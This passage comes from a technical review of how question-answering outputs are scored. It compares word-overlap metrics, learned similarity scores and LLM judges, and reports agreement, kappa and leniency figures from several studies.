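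One remedy is to shorten every system's answers in the same way before scoring them, as in *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026). Without that step, a correct answer with redundant detail could rank below a wrong answer worded more like the reference.

Choosing a better threshold for F1 helps only a little. Huang (2022), in *'Tis but Thy Name*, argued that no F1 threshold tracks correctness well, because the score treats differences in wording and differences in meaning alike. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, tested six thresholds. After discarding questions with wrong references, they marked 1,288 answers from eight open models by hand and measured how well each metric's verdicts correlated with their own, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Exact match reached 0.22. F1 reached 0.45 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.40 at 0.5 and 0.24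 at 0.8. The three LLM judges ranged from 0.65 to 0.85. Only one person marked each answer, but a few marking errors could not explain so wide a gap between F1 and the LLM judges.

### What more forgiving matchers let through

Matchers that allow for different wording accept most of the correct answers that exact match rejects. Of 493 such answers, BEM still rejected 217, the InstructGPT judge 149 and the GPT-4 judge 137. However, these matchers also accept some incorrect answers.

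Kamalloo and colleagues examined the 86 zero-shot InstructGPT answers that people had marked wrong and found that 47 were unsupported, meaning that no source backed what they stated. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. These errors amount to about 10%, 6% and 3% of all 301 questions. In one case, when asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT replied with a detailed, natural-sounding sentence about Jack Nicholson, who won in 1976. Exact match rejects such answers for the wrong reason, since it would also reject a true sentence of the same length.

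The false acceptances changed the ranking. The InstructGPT judge put zero-shot InstructGPT first, scoring it 5.7 points above its human score and the few-shot version 8 points below its human score. BEM also reversed the order of the two versions, and GPT-4 rated them equal. Still, the InstructGPT judge's 5.7-point error on the zero-shot version was far smaller than exact match's 58.8-point error. These judges are models from 2022 and 2023, so the counts are a poor guide to how many unsupported answers a current judge would accept.

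In *PEDANTS*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) found a second kind of false acceptance, which affects very short answers. For each of seven metrics, they read 63 cases in which the metric and human markers disagreed. Two neural similarity scores, BERTScore and a matcher fine-tuned for answer correctness, often treated pairs such as "king" and "queen", "left" and "right" or "apple" and "pear" as equivalent. These models represent words partly by the words that appear around them, and opposites appear in much the same sentences. A one-word answer has no other words to pull the score down. Word overlap avoids this error because "queen" shares no token with "king" and scores 0.

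BLEURT also builds on BERT, so it is worth testing on such pairs before using it on short answers. Li and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wang and colleagues that found BERTScore and BLEURT no better than the standard matching scores for judging answers.

The PEDANTS metric uses seven rules borrowed from quiz competitions, whose judges have had to decide for decades which answers count. They include accepting common aliases, accepting extra detail that contradicts nothing, and requiring exact dates and numbers unless the question asks for an approximation. Under these rules "Joseph Biden" is right for "Joe Biden", and "2021" is wrong for "Jan 20, 2021". Both answers have an F1 of 0.5, so no single F1 threshold can separate them. PEDANTS therefore first predicts the question type and which rule applies, then feeds those predictions, together with token precision, recall and F1, into a small statistical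 classifier. Its weakness is vocabulary, because it cannot recognize that "chilly" means much the same as "cold" if "chilly" was not in its training data.

The two studies disagree about dates. Kamalloo and colleagues accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as the date of the 50th star. Li and colleagues would reject "1960" if the reference were the full date, and they count GPT-4 as wrong when it accepts "2018" for "March 25, 2018". Some of the 15.0% of mismatches that Kamalloo and colleagues attribute to exact match would therefore be correct rejections under Li and colleagues' rules. A benchmark can avoid this by specifying in the question how precise the answer must be.

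### Long answers

Extra length lowers a candidate's ROUGE score when the reference is short. When the reference is a paragraph or more, a longer candidate can score higher because it matches more of the reference's common words.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed how far this can go. They used ELI5, a dataset of paragraph-length explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", with about 12 human answers for each question. ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, on the validation questions were:

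| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 |
| A human answer to some other question, picked at random | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' own system | 24.4 |

Five copies of the question, submitted as an answer, scored higher on ROUGE-L than two real systems. Krishna and colleagues' system scored higher than the human answers, but volunteers who compared its answers with the longest human ones preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with 18% ties. Cutting the system's answers short lowered their ROUGE-L. Reddit users can read earlier answers before they post and may avoid repeating them, which lowers the overlap among human answers. That could explain some of the human answers' low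 score, but not why five copies of the question scored so well.

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness on a larger scale, with 1,618 questions in English and Chinese, expert-checked references, and 7,323 pairs of answers. For each pair, human annotators chose the answer that better covered the reference, or called a tie. A metric's choice was the answer it scored higher. ROUGE-1 agreed with the annotators on 52.6% of pairs and BERTScore on 53.3%, while a separate group of people with doctorates agreed with them on 79.9%. The best automatic metric in the main comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini, reached 60.9%, and GPT-5 reached 62.5% in an additional test.

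Fan and colleagues picked pairs that were close in quality, so these rates are lower than they would be for answers that clearly differ. The set-up also puts ROUGE at a disadvantage, because it counts a tie only when two ROUGE scores agree to three decimal places, so ROUGE must miss nearly all the pairs that people judged equal. LLM judges rarely called ties either.

The score goes wrong in one of their examples, which asks why drinking water does not make kidney stone pain worse. The reference explains that the extra urine pushes the stone out. One reply explains that the greater volume of fluid keeps the stone from getting stuck. Another claims that the pain does get worse and then complains about medical staff. Both replies are full of "kidney stone" and "pain", and the few words about fluid that answer the question are a small part of the words counted.

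### Eight kinds of answer in order of quality

Marking an answer right or wrong hides the difference between an incomplete answer and one with a false addition. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes, ranked from best to worst. A metric does well if its scores follow the same order. The paper's running example is a request to name three cities in Europe. In the table, the sample answers are invented, the reference is "Paris, Rome and Berlin", and ROUGE-1 ignores the word "and". The last column shows the average score, out of 100, that the paper's own metric, CAP, gave to answers that a person had put in each class.

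| Class | Sample answer | ROUGE-1 | Mean CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Berlin | 1.00 | 98.6 |
| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Germany | 0 | 86.8 |
| Alternative but correct | Madrid, Vienna and Prague | 0 | 31.7 |
| Correct with a true addition | Paris, Rome and Berlin, three capitals | 0.75 | 49.9 |
| Partial | Paris and Rome | 0.80 | 78.0 |
| Correct with a false addition | Paris, Rome, Berlin and Toronto | 0.86 | 38.5 |
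| Wrong | Toronto, Lima and Osaka | 0 | 14.6 |
| Contradicting the reference or the question | Europe has no cities | 0 | 4.2 |

The first three classes count as equally good, but ROUGE-1 gives two of them the same score as the two worst classes. It also ranks the answer containing Toronto above both the partial answer and the one with a true addition.

CAP, which stands for Context-Aware Precision, works in two steps. A small language model first turns the question and each answer into a statement, so that "Paris" becomes a full sentence that responds to the question. A second model then estimates the probability that one statement implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The score is:

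- score in one direction = P(implies) + 0.30 × P(neither)
- CAP = 0.85 × score from reference to candidate + 0.15 × score from candidate to reference

The dataset contains 8,827 answers to school and university questions, and 7,827 of them served for the comparison. Yotkova and colleagues measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the better of two answers from differently ranked classes, where guessing would be right half the time. They also singled out pairs of neighbouring classes:

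| Metric | All pairs (%) | Equivalent above partial (%) | True addition above false addition (%) | True addition above partial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 55.35 | 23.21 | 27.74 | 27.37 |
| BERTScore | 56.18 | 51.86 | 30.88 | 32.02 |
| COMET | 61.10 | 47.36 | 41.61 | 26.88 |
| CAP | 77.70 | 59.73 | 69.48 | 16.34 |

ROUGE-L does worst at ranking equivalent answers above partial ones, because a partial answer repeats some of the reference's words and an equivalent answer replaces them. Some figures are far below 50% partly because ties count as errors. COMET, like BLEURT, is a learned score from machine translation.

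CAP's lead should be discounted somewhat because Yotkova and colleagues chose its weights, and the model that judges implication, on 1,000 items held out from the same dataset. An LLM, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, also wrote the candidate answers to fit each class, and most of the labels come from that process. People relabelled 18.56% of the items and agreed with the original labels well beyond chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

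Neither point seems large enough to remove CAP's lead. The five weight settings they report scored between 74.2% and 77.0% on the held-out items, so tuning the weights made a difference of about three points. CAP did slightly better with the human labels than with the LLM's. More seriously, they did not test BLEURT or an LLM judge on the same pairs, so the comparison does not show that CAP beats the main alternatives to word overlap.

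The formula also explains CAP's own mistakes. Suppose the second model is always certain. The reference "Paris, Rome and Berlin" implies the partial answer "Paris and Rome", but not the reverse, so the partial answer scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.895. An answer that adds something true to the reference implies the reference but does not follow from it, so it scores 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. "Madrid, Vienna and Prague" neither implies the reference nor follows from it, so it scores 0.30.

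This last class is common in practice. When people sorted about 1,000 GPT-4o answers to the same kind of question, they classed 235 as correct alternatives to the reference. CAP gave these an average score of 31.6, lower than its averages for partial answers (35.6) and for correct answers with false additions (36.6), though the 36.6 average comes from only six answers.

### When word overlap is good enough

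Overlap scores cost almost nothing. When Li and colleagues timed several metrics on 10,000 answers, exact match and F1 took 0.05 minutes, PEDANTS took 1 minute, and GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. Those are 2024 prices, but a string comparison will always be cheaper than an LLM judge. It also gives the same score every time, on any computer, whereas scores from a judge accessed through a company's interface can change when the company updates the model.

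Word-overlap metrics can also be accurate enough when answers are short and the references list the acceptable variants. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their experiment on 444 questions from the 2002 TREC evaluation, whose references are regular expressions, patterns that can each match several forms of an answer. Scoring with these patterns ranked the seven systems they tested in the same order as human judges did, apart from the two InstructGPT versions. The pattern-based scores were 9.9 points too low on average, compared with 24 points for exact match on NQ-Open.

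Overlap scores work especially well on names, because there are few ways to write one. For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) collected questions about local facts from native speakers of Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian. Most of the answers are short noun phrases, typically containing the name of a place or person. Overlap scores agreed surprisingly well with human marks, which the researchers attributed to the many names in the answers.

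Average overlap scores can also agree with an LLM judge's scores when an experiment varies something other than answer style. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compares models on questions asked in one message and the same questions spread over several. Across combinations of model, dataset and search method, the loss in F1 and the loss in LLM-judge score correlated at 0.94 to 0.96. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a GPT-5 judge and F1 ranked the experimental conditions in the same order, but one of the gaps was larger under the judge because two models had lost F1 points by habitually adding an explanation to a yes or no.

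Lists of accepted answers are never complete at first, but the systems being tested can help complete them. During the development of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), many models kept giving the same unlisted answer to some items, and it turned out to be a valid synonym.

Most exact-match errors are also correct answers marked wrong. In *SanSi* (2026), 9,144 answers matched a reference exactly, and the LLM grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, accepted every one. An exact match is safe to count as correct, as long as the reference is right, so only the failures need rechecking. Ho and colleagues found that running their judge on the failures alone gave nearly the same results as running it on every answer.

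Listing accepted variants works reasonably well for FanOutQA's references, because loose accuracy checks for each item separately. If each of five items has three acceptable forms, a list of 15 strings covers them all, while matching the whole answer at once would take 243. The references in the Neuro-Conceptual AI study are full sentences about how one state leads to another, and nobody could list all the correct ways to write them.

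## How does an LLM judge grade an answer, and how often does it agree with people?

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade answers. It can accept a correct sentence that isn't listed as a variant, which no overlap score can do. Its grade depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the rule that turns the model's reply into a number. FanOutQA's judge illustrates all three.

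### FanOutQA's six options

Zhu and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. Their prompt contains the question, the reference (labelled as an expert's answer) and the candidate (labelled as a submission). They instruct the judge to compare the factual content of the two answers, ignore style, grammar and punctuation, and pick one of six options. The last column of the table shows which option each invented answer about New York and Los Angeles fits, going by the options' wording.

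| Option | How the candidate relates to the reference | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has only part of its content, with no conflict | 0 | Incomplete answer |
| B | Has all of its content and more, with no conflict | 1 | False remark about Chicago |
| C | Has all the same details | 1 | Both figures, Los Angeles first |
| D | Disagrees with it | 0 | Swapped figures |
| E | Differs in ways that do not matter factually | 1 | Paraphrase with rounded figures |
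| F | Does not answer the question, or is invalid | 0 | Refusal to answer |

The judge has to write out its reasoning before it picks a letter, because a language model writes from beginning to end and reasoning written after the letter could not change it. The judge repeats the letter on the last line. A program reads the end of the reply and gives 1 for B, C or E and 0 for anything else, including a reply that ends without a letter.

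The answer with swapped figures, which got full marks on several overlap metrics, gets 0 from the judge. The paraphrase gets 1 if the judge treats rounding as harmless. Zhu and colleagues also found the judge more robust than string matching to misspellings and to substitutions such as "1 trillion" for "1000 billion".

The scoring rule mainly rewards completeness. On a question with five items, a candidate with four correct items and nothing else is an A and scores 0, the same as a candidate with five wrong items. A system that knows only four items can therefore guess the fifth without lowering its score, because a wrong guess turns the A into a D, which also scores 0, and a correct guess earns full marks. Extra material doesn't lower the score as long as it doesn't conflict with the reference. The remark about Chicago is false, but the reference has no figure for Chicago, so by the wording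 of option B the answer scores 1. A judge that checked the remark against its parametric knowledge might pick D instead.

The judge's score is close to FanOutQA's strict accuracy, except that it allows for different wording and penalizes contradictions. It lies between strict and loose accuracy for every model in every setting. For Claude 2.1 with the relevant articles, it was 0.470.

Giving no partial credit also makes good answers look poor. Zhu and colleagues had 14 volunteers answer ten questions each with access to Wikipedia. The volunteers scored 45.2% with the judge, 68.5% on loose accuracy and 84.7% when marked by hand. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low judge score to the lack of partial credit, which the hand marking seems to have allowed. The gap of almost 40 points between the judge and the hand marking is therefore not the judge's error rate. The study does not report how often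 the judge and a person agreed on individual answers.

Other scoring rules separate incomplete answers from wrong ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models know that sources disagree about a fact, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, marks each answer as complete, partial or failed, and a single incorrect item is enough for a fail. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, answered 52.4% of the questions completely and 45.3% partially, and failed 2.4%. FanOutQA's rule would score both partial and failed answers as zero, so Kimi K3 would seem to be wrong about as often as right. Anyone who runs FanOutQA's judge can avoid this by saving the letters in its replies, which give the shares of As and Ds.

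### Three scores called "GPT judge"

The term "GPT judge" refers to at least three different measurements. The oldest comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. For example, one question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens. GPT-judge is a version of GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT's models, fine-tuned to classify answers as true or false. Its training data were about 6,900 true and false reference answers and about 15,500 language-model answers that people had labeled.

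This judge sees the question and the candidate answer but no reference answer. It doesn't need one because its training data included every question in the benchmark, so it has in effect learned the answers. Lin and colleagues built it only for those 817 questions, and it has had no such training for others.

FanOutQA's judge is an off-the-shelf GPT-4 with a prompt and a reference, so it works on any question that has a reference answer. It also treats refusals differently from Lin and colleagues, who measure whether an answer avoids stating anything false. They count "No comment" as true and use a separate classifier to measure whether an answer is informative. A refusal is an F under FanOutQA's options and scores 0. This difference matters in practice because GPT-4 refused to answer 44% of FanOutQA's questions in the closed-book setting.

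Kang and colleagues reused the FanOutQA judge's name, but they describe their score as measuring logical coherence as well as factual agreement. An answer can be coherent but wrong, such as "New York: 1970358, Los Angeles: 7891957". A single score for both qualities doesn't show which one raised or lowered it, and it isn't comparable with FanOutQA's figures.

### Early comparisons with human marks

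Lin and colleagues compared their judge with ROUGE-1 and BLEURT on answers that people had already marked. Each question has several true and several false references. For ROUGE-1 and BLEURT, an answer counted as true if its closest true reference scored higher than its closest false one. They trained the judge on answers from some families of models and tested it on a family they had left out. The table gives the percentage of answers on which each metric matched the human mark, for six of the 20 sets of answers. The first column is a dummy metric that labels every answer false.

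| Source of the answers | Always "false" | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard prompt | 79.6 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-3, prompt encouraging truthful answers | 41.9 | 91.9 | 94.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-3, prompt encouraging false answers | 87.5 | 84.8 | 82.3 | 93.6 |
| GPT-3, long answers | 64.3 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 79.8 |
| UnifiedQA, largest version | 46.1 | 68.1 | 70.5 | 91.1 |
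| A person | 6 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 89.5 |

GPT-judge outperforms ROUGE-1 and BLEURT in every row of the table, but it is less reliable on long, qualified answers. For example, when asked what ugly ducklings become when they grow up, a person replied that in Hans Christian Andersen's tale the duckling becomes a swan, and GPT-judge wrongly marked this false.

An agreement rate means little unless the reader knows what share of the answers were true. When the prompt encouraged false answers, 87.5% of the answers were false, so the dummy metric, which calls every answer false, matched people more often than ROUGE-1 or BLEURT did. In the last row, 94% of the person's answers were true, so a metric that called every answer true would have matched the human marks 94% of the time, compared with 89.5% for GPT-judge.

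Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, made the comparison on ordinary factual questions. They built EVOUNA, the collection whose labels Feng and colleagues later checked against the facts. Its five systems are FiD, which looks up documents and returns short phrases, and the chattier GPT-3.5, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Bing Chat. The judge was GPT-3.5, which received the question, the references and the candidate and had to reply yes or no. The other metrics were lexical matching (whether the candidate contains a reference, or equals one in FiD's case), BERTScore and BLEURT. Wang and colleagues set pass thresholds for the last two. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched human marks on questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches:

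| Source of the answers | Lexical matching | BERTScore | BLEURT | GPT-3.5 as judge | A second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 89.7 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 74.1 | 84.1 | 96.8 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 | 96.6 |
| Bing Chat | 82.3 | 67.5 | 82.8 | 69.5 | 95.5 |

The judge was the best automatic metric for FiD's short phrases but fell well behind lexical matching on Bing Chat. People marked 79.9% of Bing Chat's answers correct, placing it among the two best systems, but the judge marked 54.1% correct and ranked it last. Length is probably the main reason. FiD's answers averaged about 5 tokens and Bing Chat's about 50, and the judge's accuracy fell from 90% on answers of up to 35 tokens to 60% at around 90 tokens and 40% beyond 175. For long answers, the human markers had a rule to mark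 the direct answer and ignore the explanation after it. The judge's prompt had no such rule, but adding one did not help.

These figures depended heavily on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues told the judge to think step by step and give its verdict at the end, as FanOutQA's prompt does, its accuracy on Bing Chat rose from 69.5% to 80.4%. When they told it to give the verdict followed by a reason, accuracy fell to 55.6%. On FiD's short phrases, both changes slightly lowered accuracy, so no single prompt was best even for one judge.

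GPT-3.5 is long out of date as a judge, and its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The EVOUNA results are still useful because they include both kinds of error, which shows what an agreement rate leaves out.

### Agreement, kappa and leniency

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which a metric and a person give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and more of it when most answers are right or most are wrong. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the expected luck:

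- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two markers would agree if each kept their own pass rate but passed answers at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the EVOUNA answers to Natural Questions, people passed 72.1% of the answers and GPT-3.5, as judge, passed 61.1%. By chance, both would pass 0.721 × 0.611 = 0.44 of the answers and both would fail 0.279 × 0.389 = 0.11, so chance agreement is 0.55. Their observed agreement was 0.823, so kappa is (0.823 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or 0.61.

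Kappa treats the two kinds of error alike, so a second measure is needed to show which kind a judge tends to make. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) define *leniency* as the share of a judge's errors that come from passing wrong answers rather than failing right ones, so 50% means that the two are equally common. The next table gives kappa and leniency for the four EVOUNA metrics, calculated from the shares of right and wrong verdicts that Wang and colleagues report. For BLEURT they report only accuracy and F1, so its values are approximations derived from those two figures.

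| Metric | Agreement | Kappa | False acceptances (% of answers) | False rejections (% of answers) | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical matching | 84.3% | 0.66 | 1.1 | 14.7 | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 82.3% | 0.61 | 3.3 | 14.3 | 19% |
| BLEURT | 80.3% | about 0.4 | about 17 | about 3 | about 87% |
| BERTScore | 71.3% | 0.29 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 51% |

BLEURT and the judge differ by only two points in raw agreement with people, but BLEURT, at the threshold Wang and colleagues chose, passed about 88% of the answers, while the judge passed 61% and people passed about 72%. A study that used BLEURT would have reported the same five systems as 27 points more accurate, on average, than a study that used the judge. Kappa reflects part of this problem. BLEURT's kappa is much lower than the judge's because BLEURT passes so many answers, and a metric that passed every answer would agree with people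 about 72% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

BERTScore has the opposite problem. It has the lowest agreement and kappa, yet it passed 72.5% of the answers, almost exactly the share that people passed, because its false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. Comparing only average pass rates would therefore make it look excellent.

Human markers don't always agree with each other, which limits how closely a metric can be expected to match them. When a second person marked 500 answers from each system, the kappa between the two people ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 on Natural Questions and from 0.97 to 1.00 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. A metric with a kappa of 0.9 against a human marker on Natural Questions would therefore agree with that person about as well as another person does.

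### Sixty judges on the same 600 answers

Current judges are much better. In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 60 judge designs, which combined ten reasoning models (models that work through a problem before replying) with three prompt lengths and two levels of reasoning effort. Each design graded the same 600 answers, written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The judge received the question, the reference answer and Gemini's answer, and returned a verdict of correct or incorrect. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, with individual designs ranging from 92.7% to 98.3%.

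These accuracy figures only partly measure agreement with people, because people chose the correct label only when fewer than 90% of the 60 judge designs gave the same verdict. Otherwise, the judges' shared verdict became the label. All 60 judges agreed on 429 answers, so every judge is right on those by construction. At least 90% of the judges, but not all, agreed on another 124. People labeled the remaining 47, and the judges were right on only 64.4% of those.

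The judges' true average accuracy on ordinary answers must be well above 64.4%, because that figure comes from the 47 answers that divided them most. It could be below 96.5%, since a mistake shared by all the judges would go undetected. If they were all wrong on 5% of the 429 unanimous answers, their average accuracy would fall by 3.6 points, to about 93%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff acknowledge that this possibility weakens their accuracy findings. The differences between judges are more reliable, because they do not depend on the unanimous answers.

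Those differences are mostly in the direction of the errors. Each model gave 3,600 verdicts in total, and multiplying its errors by its leniency gives the counts below for six of the ten models:

| Judge | Accuracy | False acceptances | False rejections | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 | 78.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.4% | 71 | 21 | 77.2% |
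| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 78 | 55 | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 57 | 72 | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | 41.1% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra differ by 56.1 points in leniency but by 1.5 points in accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have nearly the same accuracy but differ in whether they lean towards passing or failing answers. A judge's effect on a benchmark score depends on the difference between the number of answers it wrongly passes and the number it wrongly fails. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 202 more answers than the labels did, which would raise the reported accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5.6 points. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28 fewer, which would lower it by 0.8. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash may favour answers from a model by the same company, but they could not test this because they had answers from only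 one system.

Leniency is the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the judge accepts. Kimi K3's leniency is 77.2% and GPT-5.6 Terra's is 41.1%, but they accepted nearly the same number of wrong answers, 71 and 65. Kimi K3's leniency is higher mainly because it hardly ever rejects a right answer.

Detailed prompts made the judges stricter but not more accurate. Average leniency fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with the longest one, and nine of the ten models became stricter. The longest prompt reduced false acceptances from about 330 to 249 but raised false rejections from about 76 to 226, so total errors rose from 406 to 475.

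Some of the extra rejections may not be real mistakes. The longest prompt told the judge to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to fail a response for one critical mistake even if its final answer looked plausible. A judge that followed this instruction would fail some answers that the other designs passed, and scoring against the majority vote would count those verdicts as wrong. The study's results don't show whether the judge misread an answer or applied a stricter standard.

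Reasoning effort made almost no difference. Accuracy was 96.4% at low effort and 96.5% at the default, and leniency changed by about two points. The choice of model mattered most. Two judge designs that differed only in the model gave opposite verdicts on 4.1% of all answers and on 36.5% of the 47 that people had to settle. A benchmark of mostly unclear cases would therefore give quite different results under different judges, even though each scores above 90% on a mixed set.

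Most researchers do not find out whether their LLM judge is too generous or too strict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies with an LLM judge explicitly checked it against human judgement. *Beyond Case Law* did check, and its figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.74 and a leniency of about 8%, compared with an average leniency of 68% over the 60 designs. Its judge was too strict, so lowering the scores on the assumption that LLM judges are generally too generous would have made the error worse.

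## When does a judge reward wrong content?

Judges have passed wrong answers since researchers began using them, including many of the unsupported answers in Kamalloo and colleagues' 2023 study. A judge can do this because its instructions allow it, because it relies on what it learned in training instead of the reference answer, or because it tends to pass any answer. Rewriting the prompt can fix the first problem but helps much less with the other two.

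### Instructions that let errors through

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to sound warmer and measured how many more mistakes they made on factual and medical questions. GPT-4o graded the replies using a rubric, the part of a judge's prompt that defines a correct answer. Under this rubric, a reply is correct if any part of it agrees with the correct answer, and incorrect only if it gives a listed wrong answer or directly contradicts the correct one.

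This rule suits chatty replies, which surround the answer with other material, but it also allows false claims. For example, a warm model was asked in which North African country the fashion designer Yves Saint Laurent was born. It replied that he was born in Oran, Algeria, and that his family moved to France when he was six months old. He actually moved to Paris in his teens. The reply names the right country and nothing in it contradicts "Algeria", so it is correct under the rubric.

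The table shows how that reply and three invented ones fare under stricter rules:

| Reply (the reference is "Algeria") | Any part matches | Matches, with no contradiction of the reference | Every claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Algeria, but his family left for France when he was six months old | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Algeria, or possibly Morocco | Pass | Fail | Fail |
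| Morocco | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The middle rule resembles the grading template that OpenAI published with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. It requires the important information in the reference and, much like FanOutQA's option D, rejects answers that contradict the reference. It catches the hedged reply but not the false story about the family, because the reference doesn't mention the family. Only the strictest rule catches the story, and to apply it with a one-word reference, the judge would have to look the claim up or rely on its parametric knowledge.

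The permissive rubric also has no rule for grading a reply that meets both its condition for correct and one of its conditions for incorrect, as the hedged reply would if the listed wrong answer were "Morocco".

Comparing a judge's marks with people's marks doesn't reveal that a rubric is too permissive if the people use the same rubric. Two of the researchers marked 235 replies by the same criteria as GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on 95.7% of replies, and GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2% and with the other on 86.0%. These figures show that GPT-4o applied the rubric roughly as intended. But if the researchers and GPT-4o all pass the reply about Saint Laurent, that counts as agreement.

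Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. Their rubric probably undercounts errors in both the warm and the original models. If warm models add more false small talk to correct answers, the rubric also understates the increase, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test this.

The tone of the instructions can also change a weak judge's verdicts. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters as judges of maths, science and general-reasoning answers. A prompt that told the judge to give partial credit and forgive minor errors reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 86.8% to 76.6%, because the model began to pass wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The same prompt barely changed the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, from 89.5% to 89.4%. A prompt that told the judge to be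 strict caused the opposite error in Phi-4-mini. When that model reasoned at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7%, because it began to reject correct answers.

### What judges do with a false reference

Lee and colleagues tested whether judges go by the reference they receive by replacing correct references with false ones. For each question they had GPT-4o write one sentence that gave the original answer and one that gave the false answer. They then paired each sentence with each reference. One of their questions asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference is Bing Russell, an American actor:

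| Reference | Candidate names | Verdict that follows the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA (questions about people and things of varying fame) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, whose answers change at different speeds. They made the false references in two main ways. A *random swap* replaces the correct answer with another of the same type from the dataset, such as a different person's name. A *plausible swap* replaces it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for a question about what Iceland is made up of. They kept a plausible swap only if none of the 13 judges accepted it as the answer when asked directly. The judges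 were three GPT models, three Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba.

Most judges were right more than 90% of the time with the original references. The table shows results for seven of them on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns give the share of candidates that the judge passed when the reference was false. A judge that always followed the reference would score 0 in the first of these and 100 in the second.

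| Judge | Accuracy, original reference (%) | Accuracy, false reference (%) | Passed a true answer that contradicts the reference (%) | Passed a false answer that matches the reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 18.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 57.9 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 76.9 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 76.0 | 92.7 |
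| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 25.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 8.2 | 98.8 |

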